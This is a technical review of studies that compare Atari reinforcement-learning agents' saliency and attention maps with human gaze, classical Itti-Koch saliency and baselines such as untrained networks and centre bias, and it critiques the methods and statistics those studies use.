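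Mousavi and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than the one they make, but it is still interesting. In four of five games, an attention layer trained only on the game's score matched people's judgements of what to watch much better than the Itti-Koch and graph-based saliency maps did. The difference is large in Breakout and Pong. They didn't score an untrained copy of the network, so it is unclear how much of the match came from learning the game. They also didn't score a centred Gaussian or the average click map, which might have done as well as the attention map in a game like Enduro.

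### Attention layers against recorded gaze

With the *Atari-HEAD* recordings, researchers could replace the clicks with gaze data. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, used an early release with 44 hours of play in 16 games. They trained actor-critic agents on six games for up to 50 million steps, with five random starting points per design, and scored the maps in the five games that had gaze data. They ran the agents on frames from human play, so they could use the recorded gaze directly, without a gaze network.

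Nikulin and colleagues' own design, FLS, adds an attention layer to a standard Atari network. The layer weights each cell by log(1 + eˣ), which is always positive, and the weights don't have to sum to 1. In the "sparse" version, the cells are as coarse as those of Mousavi and colleagues. The "dense" version has much smaller cells and gives sharper maps, but the agent plays worse. Nikulin and colleagues compared both versions with two earlier designs, DAQN and RS-PPO. DAQN is a memoryless version of a 2015 attention network. RS-PPO uses a module from *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018), which uses "gaze" to mean the agent's map, not human eye movements.

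Some of the designs add up the weighted cells before choosing an action, as Mousavi and colleagues' agent does. This "sum-pooling" discards each cell's position. Each entry below gives NSS followed by shuffled AUC. Any fixed map scores about 0.5 on shuffled AUC.

| Design | Breakout | Enduro | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest | Space Invaders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAQN | 1.34 / 0.76 | 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.88 / 0.60 | 0.33 / 0.50 | 1.90 / 0.68 | 1.01 / 0.61 |
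| RS-PPO | 0.95 / 0.65 | 0.92 / 0.55 | 0.94 / 0.63 | 0.96 / 0.63 | 1.78 / 0.68 | 1.11 / 0.63 |
| Sparse FLS | 0.51 / 0.53 | 1.59 / 0.53 | 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.56 / 0.45 | 1.66 / 0.66 | 0.99 / 0.54 |
| Sparse FLS, sum-pooling | 0.75 / 0.61 | 0.25 / 0.54 | 0.62 / 0.52 | 0.29 / 0.49 | 1.57 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.56 |
| Dense FLS, sum-pooling | 1.39 / 0.70 | 0.63 / 0.58 | −0.14 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.69 | −0.23 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.60 |

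Nikulin and colleagues conclude that none of the models is a clear winner, which is fair, and that all of them do better than random, which is true of the averages but not of every game. The dense design has a negative NSS in two games, and three shuffled AUC entries are below 0.5.

The scores also vary considerably between agents of the same design. In Enduro, DAQN's NSS is 0.59, with a spread of 0.36 across the five training runs. Mousavi and colleagues appear to have used only one agent per game, so their scores could have been noticeably different by chance.

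DAQN is the closest of these designs to Mousavi and colleagues' agent, and the two studies share three games. The earlier agent's attention map had an NSS of 1.33 in Breakout, 0.70 in Enduro and 0.57 in Seaquest, measured against clicks. DAQN's scores against recorded gaze are 1.34, 0.59 and 0.33. The games rank in the same order, and the scores for Breakout and Enduro are close, which suggests that clicks were a tolerable substitute for gaze. But DAQN's shuffled AUC is well above chance only in Breakout. In Enduro and Seaquest, its map gives little information about where the player looks on a particular frame, as opposed to where players look in general.

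Higher-scoring agents did not have more human-like attention. Sparse FLS outscored DAQN and RS-PPO in every game but had the lowest average shuffled AUC. This may be because its later layers still receive every cell in its original position, so the agent can play well even if the attention layer selects very little.

Nikulin and colleagues did not run a classical baseline. They describe Mousavi and colleagues' comparison and repeat its conclusion, but do not mention that Phoenix was an exception. The nearest substitute is the Itti-Koch map in *Atari-HEAD*, which has an average NSS of −0.24 in the same five games. Every entry in the table is higher than the Itti-Koch score for that game. In Breakout, however, optical flow has an NSS of 2.24, higher than any of the attention layers.

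These comparisons across studies are rough. Each FLS input combines eight images spread over about 0.7 seconds of play at 20 frames a second. Nikulin and colleagues counted all the gaze from those images, while Zhang and colleagues scored each frame separately. The KL scores are even harder to interpret. They average between 3.2 and 3.8 for the five designs, and with the blur that Nikulin and colleagues used, a blank map would score about 4.4 for a single fixation and 3.7 for two far apart.

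### Drawing a coarse grid on the frame

Part of the NSS in the table may come from how Nikulin and colleagues drew the maps. Each cell of the 7 by 7 grid corresponds to a 36-pixel patch of the frame, and neighbouring patches start only 8 pixels apart, so they overlap heavily. The researchers give every pixel in a patch its cell's weight, then add the weights where patches overlap. A pixel near the middle of the frame therefore adds up 16 to 25 weights, while a pixel in the corner gets only one.

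Suppose an attention layer has learned nothing and gives all 49 cells the same weight. Drawn this way, its map is brightest in the middle and darkest in the corners. It would have an average NSS of about 2.0 if the player always looked within the central 20 by 20 pixels of the 84 by 84 frame, and −1.3 if the player looked at a corner. An FLS layer can easily produce equal weights, since all it takes is for its internal weights to be zero.

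This would explain why Sparse FLS has an NSS of 1.59 in Enduro but a shuffled AUC of only 0.53. The dense design has small patches that hardly overlap in this way, and its shuffled AUC is better than its NSS would suggest. A flat attention layer drawn by the same procedure would be a simple, useful baseline for any study of this kind.

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows how much a preference for the centre can contribute to the correlation between fixation maps. For still images, the average fixation map had a rank correlation of 0.203 with individual viewers' maps. Removing centre bias lowered the correlation to −0.005.

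Stretching the grid over the frame avoids the bright middle but puts the marks in the wrong places. Number the columns m from 0 to 6. The patch for column m is centred on pixel 18 + 8m, but the stretched cell is centred on pixel 6 + 12m. The error is

(18 + 8m) − (6 + 12m) = 12 − 4m

or 12 pixels at the left edge, zero in the middle and 12 pixels the other way at the right edge. An object near the side of the screen gets a mark that is too far out by a seventh of the screen's width. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, derive this displacement for filters of any size. They also point out that one object can fall in several overlapping patches and so get several marks.

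Mousavi and colleagues don't say how they enlarged their grid. If they stretched it, misplaced marks probably lowered the attention map's score, especially in Pong, where the paddles are at the sides. If they painted patches, the bright middle may have raised the score.

Pham and Cangelosi's remedy is to compute attention from filters that don't overlap, so that each cell of their 14 by 14 grid covers exactly 6 by 6 pixels. They then apply ordinary overlapping filters to help the agent learn. They trained agents on 57 Atari games and report sharp maps in all of them. They judged the maps by eye because no standard benchmark for interpretability exists, but the gaze recordings in *Atari-HEAD* would have allowed at least a partial check in up to 20 games.

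### Later comparisons with human looking

Later work has improved on parts of these tests but has not returned to the classical baselines. *Learning to Perceive in Deep Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent that sees only a small part of the screen at a time and has to choose where to look. In Pong, it kept its view slightly above the centre, whereas the researchers thought a person would watch the ball and paddle. In Space Invaders, it watched the lower rows of enemies, which seemed more human to them. They say a proper comparison would need an eye tracker.

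*CR-Eyes* makes that comparison for three games, using a gaze network trained on *Atari-HEAD*. Its agent sees one cell of a 5 by 5 grid at a time, remembers the last four, and is penalized for large eye movements. Summed over the early part of a game, the places it looked at closely resemble the human map, but the order in which it looked at them does not resemble the human order. In one Asterix scene, for example, the character is at the top left while the agent looks at an empty area on the right. A heatmap summed over a whole game can therefore look human even when the agent is looking at the wrong thing at each moment, which is a good reason to score maps frame by frame.

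The 2025 study by Krauss and Yairi is the only one of these to include a centre baseline. Its agents have no attention layer. Instead, Krauss and Yairi trained their masking network on the agents' play as well as on people's. The score is the share of predicted gaze that falls inside the selected area, divided by the area's share of the frame. A random selection scores 1. An area that covers 5 per cent of the frame and contains 16 per cent of the gaze, for example, scores 3.2.

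Across six Atari games, the agents' maps scored an average of 3.25, compared with 3.75 for the human players' maps and 2.92 for a patch in the centre of the screen. The agents' maps scored more than three times as high as a random map, but only about a tenth higher than the central patch. In Enduro, the patch scored 5.05, far above the human players' map at 3.36. The comparison slightly disadvantages the agents because Krauss and Yairi matched the patch's size to the human maps, which are smaller than the agents' in most games, and a smaller central patch usually has a higher density of gaze.

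The networks in these studies all received pixels, so contrast may have helped to produce the resemblance. Lin and colleagues instead gave their network a grid of labels for the type of object on each tile, with no colour or brightness, so its attention could not follow contrast. Its attention still matched the monkeys' gaze better than the same attention values did after the researchers shuffled them among the tiles that held objects. However, the network had learned from the monkeys' own moves, and an agent that learns from the game's score might weigh the same objects differently.

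## Testing whether an agent's saliency map only follows image contrast

The saliency map of a network that learns from pixels may highlight the things people look at simply because those things stand out. Only Guo and colleagues seem to have used the Itti-Koch map to control for this in Atari games. They measured how closely agents' maps resembled human gaze, the Itti-Koch map and a map of optical flow over the course of training.

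### The agents, the frames and the maps

Guo and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the agent's behaviour. For each of six games (Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Montezuma's Revenge, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest), they trained five agents with different random starting weights. They then recorded a fully trained agent playing each game, sampled 100 frames, and ran those frames through networks saved at ten points in training. Because the frames stayed the same, any change in the maps came from the networks.

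The agents' maps come from the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, in which the score S(i, j) is half the squared distance between the actor's raw outputs before and after blurring around the point (i, j). The program makes the altered frame I′ by mixing the original frame I with a blurred copy A:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

In the original version, the blur has a standard deviation of 3 pixels. M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades out with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Guo and colleagues scale each map to sum to 1 and average the maps of the five agents.

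The human maps are predictions from a gaze network. On recorded play, these predictions have an average CC of 0.562 with the real gaze maps. Guo and colleagues measure similarity by CC and by KL with its sign reversed, so higher values mean a closer match on both.

### Why a blur map follows contrast by construction

Rearranging the formula for I′ gives the change that the network receives:

I′ − I = M ⊙ (A − I)

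On a flat patch A equals I, so the difference, and with it the score, is zero.

Elsewhere, A − I is the difference between a pixel and the average of its surroundings. The Itti-Koch intensity channel measures almost the same thing when it subtracts a coarse scale from a fine one. For small changes, the network's response is roughly proportional to the change in its input, so

S(i, j) ≈ ½ ‖Σ_p J_p M_p (A_p − I_p)‖²

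where J_p is how strongly the outputs respond to pixel p. Training can change J, but J only multiplies the contrast. An agent can therefore learn to ignore a conspicuous object, but its map can't mark a place with no contrast nearby.

In an untrained network the J_p are random. If they are also independent and similar in size, S is on average proportional to Σ M_p² (A_p − I_p)², which measures the contrast around the point. Real networks only approximate this because neighbouring pixels share filters, but an untrained network should still produce something close to a contrast map.

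In the 80 by 80 frames that Greydanus and colleagues use, the ball in the imagined Breakout frame would be about one pixel wide and two high. Blurring would remove about 97 per cent of its brightness. A plain bar 18 pixels thick would lose half its brightness at the edges and less than 1 per cent in the middle. The ball and the edges of the wall can therefore score highly, while the empty spot where the ball is about to arrive, which a player may well be looking at, scores almost nothing.

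Contrast can also make agents seem to agree. The maps of the five PPO agents for a game have an average CC of 0.924 with one another, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence that the method is consistent. But the maps of untrained networks with different random weights might also correlate fairly well, since the networks all receive the same edges as input, and Guo and colleagues don't report that figure.

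### What changed as the agents learned

The agents' maps had an average CC of 0.170 with the human maps before training and 0.320 at the end, so just over half of the final correlation was present before the agents had learned anything. The trained agents' maps resembled the human maps more than they resembled either control.

Guo and colleagues also correlated each kind of similarity with the game score across the ten checkpoints. A positive correlation in the table means the agent's map became more like the named map as the score rose.

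| Game | Human map, CC | Human map, −KL | Itti-Koch, CC | Itti-Koch, −KL | Optical flow, CC | Optical flow, −KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.664 | 0.622 | −0.661 | −0.215 | 0.641 | 0.550 |
| Freeway | 0.878 | 0.888 | −0.078 | −0.878 | 0.765 | 0.080 |
| Frostbite | 0.791 | 0.620 | 0.688 | −0.900 | −0.087 | −0.443 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.910 | 0.893 | −0.586 | −0.806 | 0.819 | 0.809 |
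| Seaquest | 0.824 | 0.930 | −0.653 | −0.641 | −0.116 | 0.419 |
| Average | 0.813 | 0.790 | −0.258 | −0.688 | 0.404 | 0.283 |

Montezuma's Revenge is missing because the agents never learned to score in it. Guo and colleagues report an average KL divergence of 0.251 for optical flow, but their five values average 0.283.

The maps became more human-like in all five games on both measures. Guo and colleagues call the correlations significant at the 5 per cent level in every game, but on the KL measure the p-values for Breakout (0.054) and Frostbite (0.056) are slightly above 0.05.

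The Itti-Koch results are less clear. The average CC value of −0.258 combines three games near −0.6, one near zero and one strongly positive. Treating the five games as a sample gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.98 to 0.46, so this doesn't establish that learning generally moves an agent's map away from the Itti-Koch map. The KL values are negative in every game.

Frostbite has the largest disagreement, with 0.688 on CC and −0.900 on KL. A map that becomes narrower during training could produce both. Suppose the screen has five regions and the Itti-Koch map gives 40 per cent to the one with the player's character and 15 per cent to each of the others. An early agent's map gives these regions 25, 30, 15, 15 and 15 per cent. A later agent gives 96 per cent to the character and 1 per cent to each other region. CC with the Itti-Koch map rises from 0.40 to 1.00, because the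 later map has its peak in the right place. KL gets worse, from 0.08 to 1.27, because the later map is almost empty in regions that hold 60 per cent of the Itti-Koch map. (This assumes that the Itti-Koch map takes the place of the human map in the KL formula.)

Agents' maps seem to narrow during training. Greydanus and colleagues describe the early maps of their Breakout and Space Invaders agents as unfocused. The falling KL similarity to Itti-Koch may therefore mean only that the agents' maps became more concentrated while the Itti-Koch map stayed spread out. Scoring the agents' maps against a blank map at each checkpoint would test this. If similarity to the blank map fell just as much, the Itti-Koch result would be weak evidence about contrast.

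Narrowing alone does not easily explain why the agents' saliency maps grew more similar to human gaze. A map that narrowed onto the wrong object would have a higher KL divergence from the human map, but KL divergence fell in all five games.

### Whether reward takes over from contrast

Guo and colleagues conclude that image features drive the agent's attention early in training, and that reward then makes the objects associated with it more salient to the agent. This is plausible, but the correlations are weaker evidence for it than their size suggests.

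An agent's score and its saliency map's similarity to human gaze both tend to rise during training, so they would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. If each correlated at 0.9 with training time and they had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, close to the average of 0.813 that Guo and colleagues report. Guo and colleagues also calculate their p-values as if the ten checkpoints were independent, although each network is a further-trained version of the one before. Correlating the changes between neighbouring checkpoints would remove most of the shared trend.

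Guo and colleagues also took 24 finished models per game, trained with algorithms such as DQN, A2C and two evolutionary methods, and correlated the models' scores with how closely their saliency maps matched human gaze. The average correlation over five games was 0.631, ranging from 0.298 in Frostbite to 0.927 in Ms. Pac-Man. Models trained with the same algorithm probably resemble one another, so there are fewer than 24 independent cases. But the result makes it unlikely that the link between score and human-like maps is only a by-product of training time. It doesn't show whether the maps only follow contrast, because Guo and colleagues don't report how closely these models' maps match the Itti-Koch map.

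Montezuma's Revenge is harder to reconcile with that conclusion. The agents' maps became more human-like there too, but the agents never learned to score, so they can hardly have learned from reward which objects mattered. PPO still changes the network when there is no reward, for instance as the critic learns to predict a score of zero, and these changes might be enough to alter the maps. Some of the increase in the other games could have the same cause.

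The human maps are also predictions, made by a network that has much the same convolutional layers as the usual Atari agent and takes the same small grey frames as input. The two networks could agree partly because they process images alike. Guo and colleagues checked their results against real fixations on frames from human play. The average correlation between score and similarity measured by KL fell from 0.79 to 0.68, and in Frostbite it fell from 0.62 to a non-significant 0.34. When they measured similarity by recall, the share of fixated places where the agent's map is above its own average, the Frostbite correlation was −0.46. They say the check leaves their main conclusions unchanged, which is fair for most of the games but not for Frostbite.

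In three games, motion could also explain why the agents' maps became more like gaze. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, the maps became more like optical flow almost as consistently as they became more like gaze, and the same was true in Freeway when measured by CC. Moving objects in these games are often important, so the figures don't show whether an agent has learned what is dangerous or has become sensitive to movement.

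The Itti-Koch map is a weak control here because it doesn't predict gaze in these games. Its NSS against the *Atari-HEAD* recordings averages about −0.1 over the same six games, so it can't explain why an agent's map resembles gaze. Simple local contrast still could, because the Itti-Koch model plays down contrast that repeats across the frame, while an untrained network does not. The untrained network's score of 0.170 is therefore the more demanding baseline, and learning added 0.150 to it.

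### Comparing a trained network with an untrained one

This kind of control comes from research on image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of saliency map with the output of an edge detector, a fixed filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the maps looked very similar to that output, although an edge detector uses nothing from the classifier.

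They then proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back, and checks whether the map changes. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compares its maps with those of a normally trained network. Plain gradient maps passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back to the pixels, failed, and its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random.

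A one-layer network shows how edges can appear without training. It slides a single 3 by 3 filter w over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is

Σ_kl a_kl w_kl

where a_kl is 1 if the filter gave a positive result at that neighbouring position and 0 otherwise. In a flat area the nine results are all positive or all not, so every pixel has the same gradient. The pattern changes only near an edge, and the edge shows up in the map even if w is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

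Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer kind of image classifier and cites the same concern that saliency maps may act like edge detectors. The shuffled-label test has no standard equivalent for games. A researcher could train an agent on rewards unrelated to its play, which nearly happened by accident with Montezuma's Revenge.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a saliency method isn't necessarily bad if it gives similar maps for trained and untrained networks. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to mark, so both maps may correctly mark it. Yona and Greenfeld made composite pictures in which two objects appeared side by side but only one determined the label. In these, guided backpropagation marked both objects for the untrained network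 but only the relevant one for the trained network.

The objection applies to games such as Breakout, where the ball is almost the only object visible in the lower half of the black screen. An untrained network's map and an expert agent's map should therefore both mark it. A better test uses frames with several equally conspicuous objects, only one of which matters, such as a row of identical enemies with one about to fire. They all have the same local contrast, so contrast can't be the reason if the trained agent's map singles out the right one.

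Huber and colleagues ran the weight test on DQN agents in four Atari games, with 1,000 frames from each. Most of the perturbation methods did well, but the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed little when only the output layer was random. Replacing that method's blur with black circles made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of all the actions together, made the maps much more sensitive to the learned weights.

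The formula suggests why. Let h and h′ be the activity of the last hidden layer before and after the blur, and let W be the output weights. The score is S = ½‖W(h − h′)‖². If W is random, S is on average proportional to ‖h − h′‖², so the map shows how much the blur disturbed the hidden layer, whether or not this affects the choice of action. For example, if a blur raises all the actor's raw outputs by the same large amount, S is high but the action probabilities don't change.

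Guo and colleagues used this formula, so their maps may include things that the network detects but that don't affect its actions. It is unclear how much this matters for PPO, because Huber and colleagues tested only DQN, whose outputs estimate scores. Recomputing the PPO maps for the chosen action alone would show how much it matters.

Huber and colleagues also covered the whole frame and then uncovered it, starting with the most salient parts. If a map is faithful, the network's original output should return quickly. When the cover was black, the blur-based maps of Greydanus and colleagues beat a random order in all eight comparisons (four games, two kinds of output). When the cover was random noise, they did so in only three. A blur-based map depends on the agent to some extent, but it describes how sensitive the agent is to blurring, which is one kind of damage to the image.

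### Moving the objects instead of blurring them

Blurring a patch of a frame produces a picture that the game could never show, so the network's response to it may mean little. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, changed the state of the game instead. They used a version of the games that let them set every object's position, so they could move an object and have the program draw a normal frame.

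Their Breakout agent's map strongly marked a gap in the brick wall. To test whether the agent had learned to aim at gaps, they moved the wall sideways. The saliency on the gap became weaker or stronger depending on the direction, and moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore its original strength. They conclude that the agent had not learned about gaps in general. The result also counts against the map following contrast alone, because the gap had the same edges wherever it was. Its location also affected the map, presumably because the agent had repeatedly seen gaps form in the same place.

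In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, ran it backwards or replaced it with random numbers. The agent played worse, usually because it died earlier, so it evidently used the display. The saliency of the score stayed almost the same throughout. A contrast model would probably have marked the score too, since bright digits stand out whatever their value. The saliency map alone therefore couldn't have shown whether the score was salient because the agent used it or because of its contrast.

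Atrey and colleagues also tested the impression that nearby enemies in Amidar are more salient than distant ones. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04, so people watching the maps had seen a pattern that wasn't there. Such errors may be common, since the team found 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain agents' behaviour, and only three of those claims came with a further experiment.

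Huber and colleagues note that Atrey and colleagues inspected maps by hand both to choose their hypotheses and to judge the results, so the method is hard to scale. Guo and colleagues accept that saliency maps are exploratory. They suggest finding frames where the agent's map differs from human gaze, forming a hypothesis from those frames, and testing it by changing the game, but they leave those tests to future work.

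The recolouring experiment of Beylier and colleagues is a simple intervention that is especially useful for testing the role of contrast, because it keeps the game's rules and object positions the same. If an agent's saliency map follows an object through changes in brightness and the agent's score doesn't drop, contrast explains little of the map.

### Reading the two comparisons together

An agent's map can resemble gaze, the classical saliency map, both or neither. Each outcome has more than one possible cause:

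| The agent's map resembles | What it may mean | What else could cause it | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze only | The agent depends on the objects people watch | Both maps favour the centre or the player's character | Score an average gaze map and an untrained network |
| The classical map only | The network responds to whatever stands out | The agent needs conspicuous things that people remember or see from the corner of the eye | Recolour or remove those things and see whether play suffers |
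| Both | The important objects are also conspicuous | Contrast alone | Use frames where the important object doesn't stand out |
| Neither | The agent plays in its own way | The map is unreliable, or the agent plays badly | Cover the marked areas and see whether the action changes |

An experiment by Guo and colleagues shows why an agent isn't necessarily following contrast just because its saliency map resembles a classical one. They varied the discount factor γ, which sets how much later points count. In Breakout, agents with γ = 0.9 depended mainly on the ball, while agents with γ = 0.9999 depended mainly on the display of remaining lives. Classical models tend to mark such displays, but both sets of agents saw the same display with the same contrast, so contrast can't explain why only some of them relied on it. The agents with γ = 0.9999 had learned to value later points, which depend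 on the remaining lives.

A saliency map that resembles human gaze doesn't guarantee good play either. Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before the agent lost a life. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' maps were more like gaze in these frames than in ordinary ones. They infer that the agents had detected the danger but chosen a bad action. The maps may also have matched gaze better because the threat was next to the player's character, so any map that marked the character would also mark the threat. Guo and colleagues didn't test the Itti-Koch map or an untrained network's map on these frames, which would have shown whether every map matches gaze better when the action is concentrated in one place.

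In Montezuma's Revenge the resemblance fell before the agent lost a life, and Guo and colleagues infer that the agent had failed to attend to the right objects. Crowding alone would have raised the resemblance, so their explanation is more convincing here.

### The comparisons of 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons between agents and gaze have dropped the classical saliency control. In *Revealing Covert Attention by Analyzing Human and Reinforcement Learning Agent Gameplay*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) first presented their masking method as a way to reveal what players attend to without looking at it. In a revised version, they caution that some of the selected features may help predict the player's action even though the player never attended to them.

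The revised version uses the patch in the centre of the screen as its control. On average, the maps from human play matched predicted gaze better than the agents' maps or the patch did, but with only six games, neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.065 and p = 0.16). In Space Invaders, the agents' maps matched gaze better than the maps from human play.

Krauss and Yairi could easily have added an Itti-Koch control by taking the most salient cells from an Itti-Koch map, as many as there are in the central patch, and scoring them with the same formula.

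Krauss and Yairi ran a different test of whether the selected features matter. They trained new agents that saw the game only through a mask, and set the score of an agent with an unmasked view to 1 and that of random play to 0. Agents that received the 16 per cent of the picture selected from human play scored 1.10, which is not reliably different from 1. Agents that received the other 84 per cent scored 0.68, and agents that received the 16 per cent that people were most likely to look at scored 0.52. The features selected from human play were evidently useful for some reason beyond being where people look. However, the masking network sees the whole frame before it hides anything, so the shape of the mask can pass on information about the hidden parts. A mask showing the most conspicuous 16 per cent would have tested contrast in the same way, but they didn't include one.

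*CR-Eyes* compares its maps by eye and has neither a classical saliency control nor a centre-bias control. Over whole episodes of Seaquest, the agent looked mostly at the upper left, where its character starts, while people looked mostly near the centre. The maps became similar only after the researchers cut the human episodes to the length of the agent's shorter ones. The character is still near its starting point during that time, so much of the similarity may come from the character's position.

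Contrast is less likely to explain where this agent looks than where the others look. This agent sees only small parts of the screen, so a bright object it hasn't looked at can't draw its gaze. It could still learn to return to places where bright objects usually appear. The most important baseline for this agent is therefore a map of where the character and other objects usually are. Comparing its gaze with that map would show whether it responds to events in the game or only to the layout of the screen.
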